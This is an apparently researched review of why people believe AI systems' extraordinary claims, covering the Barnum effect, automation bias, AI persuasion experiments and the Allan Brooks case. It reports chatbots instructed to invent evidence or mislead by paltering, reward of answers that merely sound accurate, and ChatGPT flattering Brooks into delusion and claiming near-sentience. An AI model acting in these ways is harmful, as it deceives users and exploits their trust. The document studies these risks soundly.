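These ratings do not show that the word "AI" made a prediction more believable. The astrological prediction opened with the Moon approaching "the stoic Saturn", while the AI's opened with clicks, likes and "digital whispers", and some readers may have preferred one style to the other. The AI's prediction also had a more plausible basis. Participants had just made ten rounds of investment decisions, which a system could usefully analyse, whereas the hour of someone's birth is no evidence of how they invest. Participants were therefore sensible to rate the AI above astrology, given what the researchers had told them. The study did not include a prediction attributed to a human financial adviser, which would have been a more useful comparison.

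The participants also risked nothing by believing the predictions, since they did not have to stake any money on them. People do sometimes act on such beliefs. Lee cites a survey of more than 2,000 Americans in which about a third of millennials and a quarter of the next generation said they had made financial decisions based on their horoscope. But we cannot infer from a rating of 5 out of 7 whether someone would make such a decision based on an AI's prediction.

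### How vague statements pass for insight

The invented predictions may have seemed convincing for the same reason that people accepted Forer's personality sketches of 1949 as descriptions of themselves. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect or the Forer effect. The favourable predictions claimed that participants had "a good grasp" of their emotions when making decisions about money, and most people would probably agree that this is true of them. Participants rated the predictions 0.23 points higher for how well the predictions described them than for validity, although everyone in the same group had received much the same description.

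The effect works because the reader supplies the missing details. Someone who reads that she tends to be hard on herself will probably remember a particular evening when she was. Because the memory is specific to her, she may think the statement is too. Forer called this the "fallacy of personal validation". An 18Forty article about AI and psychics quotes the psychologist Ray Hyman's observation that a client can make almost any reading fit her own situation if the person giving it makes a plausible case for it.

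Psychics use cold reading to persuade a stranger that they know all about her. They may credit her with both a trait and its opposite, for instance that she is calm but can get very angry if provoked. They may ask, "You don't play the piano?" and claim success whether she says yes or no. They may also make many guesses quickly, so that she remembers the one that was right.

In *The LLMentalist Effect*, an essay on softwarecrisis.dev, the web developer Bjarnason (2023) argues that chatbots reproduce a psychic's con by accident. He suggests that enthusiasts are the most likely to start long conversations with a chatbot, and that publicity about AI has led them to expect intelligence. Warnings that it is "early days" give them an excuse for its mistakes. The chatbot's replies are "statistically generic" but feel specific to users, who supply the meaning themselves. Bjarnason also suspects that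 training makes this worse, because the people who rate a model's answers often lack the time or knowledge to check them and so may reward answers that merely sound accurate.

The essay argues by analogy and offers no experiment in support. Marcus, in *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, calls the essay a fantastic analysis, while Freethought Blogs' *A psychic's con* (2025) complains that the essay's title and opening statements steer readers towards scepticism before the argument begins. The suspicion about training has some support, since raters in the 2024 experiment on human feedback marked more wrong answers as right after a model had learned to please them.

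One could test the analogy by giving users replies that a chatbot had written for somebody else. Bjarnason's essay quotes an account of an astrologer who ran this kind of test by accident. He had many satisfied clients, but then realised he had miscalculated a horoscope that had delighted one of them. The client's delight was not evidence for astrology, because a wrong horoscope had produced it. The predictions given to Lee and colleagues' participants likewise had nothing to do with the participants' answers.

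Much of what chatbots do can't be done with the generic statements psychics use. A user who asks why her computer program crashes won't be satisfied with the answer to someone else's question, and no generic statement can pass for a correct proof. The comparison with psychics is therefore most useful for claims about the user herself, such as that a chatbot understands her uniquely well or can see what she will become. It doesn't explain why people believe an AI that answers factual questions.

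### When people prefer a machine's advice

Research on simpler algorithms has found both too much trust and too little. Logg and colleagues (2019) described "algorithm appreciation", in which people are more likely to follow the same advice when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that they often do so with little or no idea how the algorithm works. Because the advice is identical, Logg and colleagues' finding is more direct evidence than Lee and colleagues' ratings for the claim that a machine's name can add credibility.

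Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people avoided using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it performed better than humans. This is called "algorithm aversion". *Human aversion?* (2025) adds that people forgave the same mistakes more readily when a person made them.

These findings are compatible if people expect machines to be accurate and quickly lose confidence when they see one fail. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) reports that Castelo and colleagues (2019) found more aversion to algorithms in subjective tasks that seem to need human insight. Experts also tend to be more averse to algorithms than other people. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) mentions newer evidence that warnings and endorsements help people decide when to adjust an AI's forecasts for unusual cases.

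If these patterns hold for claims of superhuman power, people would probably doubt an AI less when it claims to forecast earthquakes than when it claims to know whom they should marry. Forecasting sounds like calculation, most users are not seismologists, and few will have seen the system's forecasts fail.

#### A chatbot against a human adviser

Jones and colleagues compared chatbots with people directly in the last of their four experiments. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers did not say which. They told the advisor which answer to defend, and the participant learned the correct answer after each conversation.

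The chatbot persuaded participants to accept its assigned answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. The difference was probably due to what the chatbot wrote. Its messages were about four times as long as the human ones, and the human advisers were ordinary people who often knew no more about the question than the person they were advising.

The experiment also gives some evidence about whether it matters that people believe their adviser is a machine. Nearly everyone who talked to the chatbot recognised it as an AI, but people who talked to a human did no better than chance, with 53% thinking they had talked to an AI. The human advisers' persuasion rates were similar whether people took them for a machine (51%) or a person (47%). This suggests that the belief mattered little once there was a real conversation. The evidence is weak because the comparison involved only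 about 120 people, and the researchers asked for their impressions at the end of the experiment instead of choosing at random whether to tell them the adviser was a machine or a person.

An AI's answer had some influence even without an argument to support it. In an earlier experiment with 420 students, some participants had no conversation and only saw a message stating that "The LLM Assistant says" a particular answer was correct. For the final question, the researchers chose one the participant had already answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and the message recommended the wrong answer. Of these participants, 17% switched to it, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Among those who had a conversation, 42% switched. No group received the same message from a human, so we can't tell how much of the 17% was due to the source being an AI.

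#### How quickly trust changes

A record of successes and failures affected trust in the chatbot much more than trust in people. The table shows how often participants in the GPT-5 experiment adopted the answer of an adviser who disagreed with them:

| Adviser | First question | After four correct recommendations | After two correct and two wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 74% | 90% | 55% |
| Another person | 50% | 51% | 45% |

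(The first column covers advisers who would be right half the time, so that the advice was about as likely to be true as it was on the final question.)

This supports both of the older findings. People trusted the chatbot more than a person at the start, and mistakes reduced its influence much more than a person's. But after two mistakes in four, the chatbot was still at least as influential as a human adviser, so aversion had mostly removed its advantage.

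Seeing an AI make mistakes also protects people less when they are unsure of the answer themselves. In the first experiment, an AI that participants had seen get four out of four questions wrong still persuaded 61% of people on a question they had felt least sure about, compared with about 40% expected by chance. When the final question was one they felt sure about, an AI with the same record persuaded only 21%. Claims of superhuman knowledge are usually about things users can't judge for themselves, so they are closer to the first case.

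### Accepting a chatbot's wrong answers

Psychologists studied automation bias long before chatbots existed. It can lead someone to follow a machine's wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine did not report it. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer such errors when they were held accountable for accuracy. Two sets of experiments published in 2026 show how readily people accept a chatbot's wrong answers, and how much it helps to give them a reason to be careful.

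#### Puzzles with a tempting answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. 121 people worked alone, and the others could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short, confident explanation.

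People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with a chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set up to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set up to give the wrong one. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people accepted wrong answers 80% of the time, but that figure covers only the puzzles where they consulted the chatbot. When it was set up to be wrong, people consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles and followed it on 79.8% of those, so they accepted its wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles.

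Even 42% overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first, and participants without a chatbot failed more than half the puzzles. The fall in accuracy, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure of the damage.

If the chatbot was right on half the puzzles, its users' overall accuracy would have been about 51%, slightly better than working alone, so using it was not obviously foolish. But they followed wrong answers almost as readily as right ones (79.8% against 92.7%). Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, a larger rise than the improvement in accuracy could justify. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers.

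People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. A one-standard-deviation increase in trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5, while the same increase in measured reasoning ability cut those odds by about three-quarters. The reasoning result conflicts with Bjarnason's claim that intelligence offers no protection, but he was writing about statements that feel personally meaningful. Reasoning ability should help more with a puzzle, where a user can find the mistake by working through it, than with a flattering description of her character.

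Time pressure and incentives changed how well people did on the puzzles, but a wrong chatbot still lowered accuracy in both cases. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* describes a second experiment with 485 people, in which half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. A third experiment offered rewards for correct answers and told participants how they had done after each one.

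#### The disappearance of "I don't know"

The researchers in those experiments did not measure how often participants declined to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, and a small model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered the questions incorrectly almost every time.

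In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. One in ten requests to the AI had failed, so the researchers repeated the experiment with saved wrong answers. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions and people with it declined 3%.

The other three experiments, numbered Studies 2 to 4, added money. Some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Studies 3 and 4, a reminder of these rules appeared with every question. People in Study 3 could choose whether to see the AI's answer, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically:

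| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The fall in correct answers means that some participants must have given up an answer they knew, or could have guessed, for the AI's wrong one. This is unusual, because people typically move only about a third of the way towards advice they receive. Study 2 also measured confidence, which, when no money was at stake, averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

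Money made people more careful. They asked for the AI's advice less often, rejected it more often and gave more correct answers. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Based on the Study 3 figures and the payment rules, a participant with AI would lose about 6 cents per question on average, while one without AI would lose about half a cent. These participants were therefore acting on a false belief at their own expense, which Lee and colleagues' participants never had to do. The sums were tiny, though, and people might be much more careful with their savings.

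Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI can't have been sensible delegation because its answers were nearly always wrong, but the participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions it was likely to get wrong. Someone who has often received correct answers from chatbots about films has some reason to expect another, and more advanced models often answered most of these questions correctly. The experiments do show that people did not notice when their usual trust had stopped being justified, and that seeing an answer made them feel they knew enough. It is unclear whether "I don't know" responses would fall as much if the AI were usually right.

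People often have a reason to doubt an extraordinary claim, unlike an answer to a film question. A person who cannot remember the turtle's colour has no competing belief when a chatbot says it was green, but she may be more suspicious if the chatbot says it can foresee market crashes. The experiments are more worrying for the supporting details of such a claim. She may accept the chatbot's account of obscure data or methods she knows nothing about, and this can make the larger claim seem better supported than it is.

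### From one success to the next claim

Seeing confirmation that an AI has been right can make people more likely to believe it when it later makes a false claim. Jones and colleagues showed this with 203 of the students in their third experiment, who discussed four questions with an AI before it tried to talk them out of a correct answer they were sure of. Of the students who had seen confirmation that the AI was right on all four questions, 67% gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those whose AI had been right just as often but who had seen no confirmation.

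It was reasonable for those students to trust the AI on the fifth question, since it had four confirmed successes on questions of the same general kind. It failed them only because the researchers had told it to switch sides. A real system could also become unreliable without warning, for instance when a user moves from a question it can answer to one it can't.

The mistake becomes more serious when the next claim is of a different kind. People's abilities often go together, so we expect a good mathematician to be good at arithmetic and perhaps at chess. An AI's abilities need not go together in this way. It might prove a difficult theorem and then get the colour of a cartoon turtle wrong. Users who judge it as they would judge a person may therefore trust it too much on a new kind of claim, even if they have checked every earlier success.

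Feedback can correct this, but only if it concerns the new claim. When students in the third experiment learned that the AI had been wrong on all four earlier questions, it persuaded only 21% of them to abandon their correct answer. Without feedback, the same record did not make the AI less persuasive. Like the students without feedback, a user who has seen an AI succeed in mathematics but has never seen it forecast an earthquake has no record that could make her doubt its earthquake forecasts.

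## How well do AI systems persuade, and does it matter whether they tell the truth?

In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. A meta-analysis that Huang and Wang published the same year found AI no more persuasive than human communicators on average.

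Researchers have since tested the first half of the forecast by telling AI systems which side to take and having them argue with thousands of people. They usually report a persuasive effect, which is the average shift in belief or attitude that a message or conversation causes. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader and rate it again. The researchers then compare them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Because the effect is an average, 10 points can mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

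### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders. The version revised in November 2026 covers four experiments, in which AI or human persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten statements about British policy and then chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person. The AI systems were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information.

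The researchers gave the human experts plenty of help. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which issues they would argue, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. This table shows each group's persuasive effect and how far the AI was ahead:

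| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers also estimated each individual persuader's effect in the first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to someone from one of the human groups.

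Coaching did not help the debaters much. Over two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's mind, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. They came back with longer messages and 54% more factual claims, but gained only about one point, which could easily be chance. (The last row of the table compares them only with the AI in their second experiment. On the same basis, the AI had led by 6.0 points before the coaching.)

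Slowing the AI down made much more difference. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held it to about 55 words every 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

At human speed, the AI was about as persuasive as a coached elite debater, which is remarkable but not superhuman. Altman's forecast has come true for text conversations where the AI can use its speed, at least against the persuaders in these experiments. The advantage may be smaller in speech, because reading a 294-word reply aloud would take about two minutes.

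The fourth experiment measured donations. After talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than a rating on a scale, though people may give more readily from a bonus they have just received. The canvassers were also probably more used to speaking than typing, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

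Most of the change in attitudes did not last. Five to ten months later, the researchers asked participants in the first three experiments for their views again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the fourth experiment received a new bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave. It is not known whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

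### Why more claims persuade more people

Speed may matter because it lets an AI make more factual claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had already found signs of this in three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. Of the strategies the models were told to use, supplying facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be as persuasive as they could. Appealing to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories, both did worse than the simple instruction.

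Some of the methods people worry about most had little effect. Tailoring arguments to a participant's opinions and background added less than half a point on average. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently differed by 3.5 points, although the researchers believe they were the same size.

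The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation better predicted how persuasive it was. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions. In the 2026 experiments, the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no detectable difference between AI and human persuaders.

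The evidence for this explanation is strong but indirect, because no experiment changed only the number of claims. Slowing the AI also shortened its messages and gave people longer to think of objections. But it lowered participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, while their ratings of enjoyment fell by only about 6. One would expect this difference if slowing the AI reduced the information it gave more than its charm.

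Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade more people. Each claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong.

Among humans, having a lot to say is often a useful sign of a strong case, because someone with a weak case may soon run out of claims. Suppose a listener cannot check any of the facts, but thinks each is 1.2 times as likely to come up if the conclusion is true as if it is false. If she treats them as independent, 12 claims multiply the odds by about 9, and 37 claims multiply them by about 850. Starting from 1% confidence in the conclusion, she would reach about 8% after 12 claims and 90% after 37.

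She is forgetting how the AI came up with the list. An AI told to defend a conclusion can find or invent 37 supporting claims whether or not the conclusion is true, so her confidence should stay close to 1%. To learn more, she would have to check some of the claims or find out how long a list the AI could produce for the opposite conclusion.

The AI moved participants in the experiments by only about 13 points on average, so they did not multiply the odds like this. But they were poor at noticing which claims were false. The proportion of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

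### What happens to accuracy

The researchers who ran the 2025 experiments used an automated fact-checker, which they compared with professional human fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the models' claims as more accurate than not. But the methods that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate.

When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10 with other instructions, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. On these figures, people heard about twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones. With the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, the researchers estimated a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations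 were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

Persuasive models may say more false things because falsehoods persuade, or because a model that makes many claims gets more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for the second explanation in 2025. They told one model to use fabricated information, which did not make it significantly more persuasive. The test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive.

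If this is right, a model with enough true facts to fill the conversation is neither more nor less persuasive when it lies, since listeners rarely notice. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a better test than political opinions of whether truth helps a persuader, because most conspiracy theories are false, while people can reasonably hold either view on a political question. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) showed that a short conversation with an AI could reduce people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and that the change was still detectable two months later. Later versions of the experiment found that the conversations worked mainly because of the facts and evidence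 in them. This agrees with Mercier's view that people respond to good arguments.

An AI can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories when it has few facts to offer. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, talking to the AI lowered participants' belief in their own theory about the event by about 7 points compared with a chat about something else. It also worked better than reading a list of the known facts. Almost nothing was known about why the gunman shot at Trump, so the model relied less on evidence and more on questions, advice to be cautious and reminders to use credible sources. The number of claims an AI makes is therefore unlikely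 to fully explain how it persuades.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) describe four experiments with 3,996 Americans that tested whether an AI could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as reduce it. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. An AI then argued either for or against the theory. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. A fact-checking model judged 91% of the theories in the first three experiments to be false.

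These are the average changes in belief, in points:

| Model | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at correcting them, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference. However, correcting a theory produced large changes in belief more often than promoting it did. In the first experiment, 16% of participants changed their belief by at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

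Participants also liked the misleading AI better. In the first experiment they rated its arguments at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the AI that argued against the theory, and said it gave them more new information. They thought the two were about equally biased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but it rose more among people the AI had misled. Costello and colleagues suggest that people found the misleading AI less adversarial because it supported a theory they already found partly credible.

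#### Holding the model to the truth

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and barely affected its ability to correct them. When it promoted a theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%. In about 15% of these conversations it failed to argue for the theory at all, and it often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts.

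Under the accuracy rule, GPT-4o still raised belief somewhat, and in the conversations where it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect. It could do this by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, someone who wants to suggest that a company hid the dangers of a drug can truthfully say that it published a trial late and that a scientist left, without mentioning that trials are often published late and that the scientist had retired. A listener who checked every statement might find nothing wrong, as with the selected true facts in the simulations of sycophancy.

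OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 mostly refused to mislead people, even when its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. When researchers told it to promote the theory, it tried to do so in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead. Belief among these participants fell by 14 points. Whether an AI spreads falsehoods as easily as facts therefore depends partly on its developers' choices.

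#### Correcting the belief afterwards

After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information. A second AI then read each conversation and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant's confidence that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the conversation with GPT-4o, then fell to 10% after the correction.

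People had held these beliefs for only minutes when the correction came, and a belief held for months may be harder to correct. The correction was also unusually thorough, because in ordinary life people misled by a chatbot rarely hear from someone who has read the conversation and knows which parts were false.

People were more reluctant to repeat what the AI had told them than to believe it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI had argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini or Grok had argued for the theory, that share rose by 4 to 9 points, and chance could explain each increase. This agrees with Mercier's point that people are more careful with a belief when it could harm them,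 in this case by damaging their reputation.

### Right and wrong answers with money at stake

A quiz offers a more direct comparison between persuading people of truths and of falsehoods, because every question has a right answer and participants can earn money by finding it. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, recruited 1,242 Americans for such a quiz. Some questions were ordinary trivia. Others had an invented wrong answer. One of these asked whether the Incas or the made-up "Shiamesh" lacked a written language. The rest asked about the near future, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks.

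Quiz-takers worked alone or chatted about each question with a persuader, which was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. On each question, the researchers assigned the persuader at random to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Both the quiz-takers and the human persuaders could earn a bonus of £10 for doing well. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, and the others scored as follows:

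| Persuader | Correct when it argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Another participant | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude's false arguments lowered people's accuracy by more than its true arguments raised it, but there were many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right and 29.8% wrong. Claude's true arguments reduced the wrong answers by 12.2 percentage points, or about 41%, while its false arguments reduced the right answers by 15.1 points, or about 22%. For human persuaders, the reductions were 26% and 11%. A likely reason true arguments had the larger proportional effect is that many of the right answers came from people who knew them, while more of the wrong ones were guesses.

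Truth therefore has an advantage when the listener already knows something about the subject, which fits the earlier evidence on prior knowledge.

Quiz-takers also became warier of Claude after it argued for a wrong answer and they remained at least 80% confident in the right one. In an exploratory analysis, they chose the answer Claude recommended 60.5% of the time after such a case, down from 72.6%. Similar experiences with human persuaders made almost no difference. People who resist once may be more sceptical in general, but that would not explain why the change appeared only with AI. A user who tests a chatbot on something she knows well may therefore be less easily misled on subjects she doesn't know.

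Schoenegger and colleagues later ran a similar quiz with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. The model was better than the human persuaders from the first quiz at leading people to wrong answers, but not significantly better at leading them to right ones. They also found that emphatic words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" might explain part of the AI models' influence. But the AI systems in the 2026 debating experiments used fewer of these words than the humans and still won, so a sober tone doesn't mean a chatbot's argument is safe to believe.

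### False explanations and bad logic

An AI can give a reason for a false claim as easily as for a true one. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested how much an explanation adds to the persuasiveness of an AI's feedback. Each of 589 participants rated 20 trivia statements or news headlines from "definitely false" to "definitely true", saw an AI's feedback on each one and could then change their rating. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw an explanation. The feedback was either honest or deceptive.

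A false verdict misled people more when it came with an explanation. Deceptive explanations also changed beliefs more than honest ones. But an honest explanation often confirms what someone already thought, which gives them little reason to change their rating, so this result does not necessarily mean that lies are more convincing in general.

The researchers illustrate the danger with an imaginary headline claiming that making vaccines is the main cause of climate change. An AI might defend it by mentioning lyophilisation and chromatography. Vaccine makers do use both processes, but there is no evidence that they produce significant greenhouse gas emissions. A reader who looks up the terms will find that they are real and may be more inclined to believe the headline.

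People did notice some bad arguments. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if it directly supports the AI's verdict, and invalid if it only appears to. Suppose a headline says that a town's water made people ill. "The water contained ten times the safe level of lead" would support the headline if true, but "The town built its reservoir in 1962" would not. Invalid explanations seemed less credible to participants and misled them less.

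Checking an argument's logic is useful because a listener can do it without outside information, but it cannot show whether the facts are true. "I correctly predicted the last fifty earthquakes, so I can probably predict the next one" is a reasonable argument, but an AI can write it without having predicted any earthquakes.

### When the AI is arguing about itself

These experiments tested how well AI systems persuade people when researchers tell them to, mostly about politics, conspiracy theories and general knowledge. None had an AI argue that it had superhuman powers, and they don't show how often an ordinary chatbot would try to convince a user that it did.

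The size of the effect may not carry over either, because Costello and colleagues chose people who were already unsure. Moving someone from 50% to 63% confidence takes a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7. A conversation with the same ratio would move someone who began with 1% confidence that a chatbot could see the future to less than 2%. Moving her by 13 points, to 14%, would take a ratio of about 16. The experiments are therefore better evidence about people who already half-believe in an AI's powers than about people who find the idea absurd.

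The participants may also differ from someone who chooses to spend her evenings asking a chatbot about its hidden abilities. The researchers paid them to take part, and all the conversations took place in text. Someone who seeks out a chatbot probably trusts it more than most people would. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, although frequent users of AI were harder to persuade.

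A user may also become suspicious when an AI praises itself, because it no longer looks like a neutral source. Participants in the debating experiments did not know whether they were talking to an AI, so we can't tell from the result how they would have reacted to an AI that seemed to have an interest in the outcome. In other research, labelling political messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, but those messages were not about the AI that wrote them.

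The mechanism is more likely than the numbers to carry over to an AI's claims about itself. An AI can produce dozens of factual-sounding claims about its training, test results and past predictions, and a user is even less able to check these than claims about housing policy. But the researchers didn't let the quiz-takers look anything up, whereas a user is free to test what the AI tells her.

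## What has happened when chatbots claimed sentience, discoveries or special powers?

Some people have believed a chatbot's extraordinary claims even though no researcher had told it to persuade them. Their conversations lasted days or weeks, and several users kept complete records. The records show what the chatbot claimed, how the user tried to check it and, in some cases, what ended the belief.

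### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, spent much of May 2025 believing that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. According to Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, it began when Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and asked ChatGPT about it. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and the chatbot called this incredibly insightful. By the 36th message, it was telling him that the most advanced thinkers were "only beginning to whisper" what he was saying. Brooks had not finished high school. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reports that he had no history of mental illness and puts the conversation at 300 hours over 21 days.

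ChatGPT called the theory "chronoarithmics", because its numbers changed over time. It claimed the theory had broken the encryption that protects banks and governments, and later in the same conversation that it had decoded a radio signal from deep space. Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police at its urging. It then told him at least one security agency was probably watching him, and he began checking the street for a black van. When he asked whether it was self-aware, it said it was not in the human sense, but that with him it was "the closest thing to sentience I've ever been".

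Brooks had doubts from the first day and kept looking for ways to settle them:

| What he did | What came back |
|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional | "Not even remotely crazy" |
| Asked it whether they were stuck in a role-playing loop | It said no, and that the discovery was real |
| Sent screenshots to four old friends | They were enthusiastic |
| Ran computer code with ChatGPT's guidance | He had no idea what the code was doing |
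| Wrote to security officials and cryptographers | One expert sent him puzzles to crack, then stopped replying |
| Asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, about the theory | It said he would be a modern Einstein if the theory were viable |
| Wrote to dozens of researchers about the alien signal | Nobody replied |
| Asked Gemini, as a neutral hypothetical, how likely such a discovery was to be wrong | It put the chance that the discovery was real at "approaching 0%" |

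Most of these checks could have had the same result whether the theory was right or wrong. Brooks asked ChatGPT for reassurance more than 50 times, but the repeated answers added little to the first. His friends had no way to judge the mathematics. Gemini's first answer was conditional, and anyone who had broken all modern encryption would deserve the comparison with Einstein, so the answer was no evidence that Brooks had.

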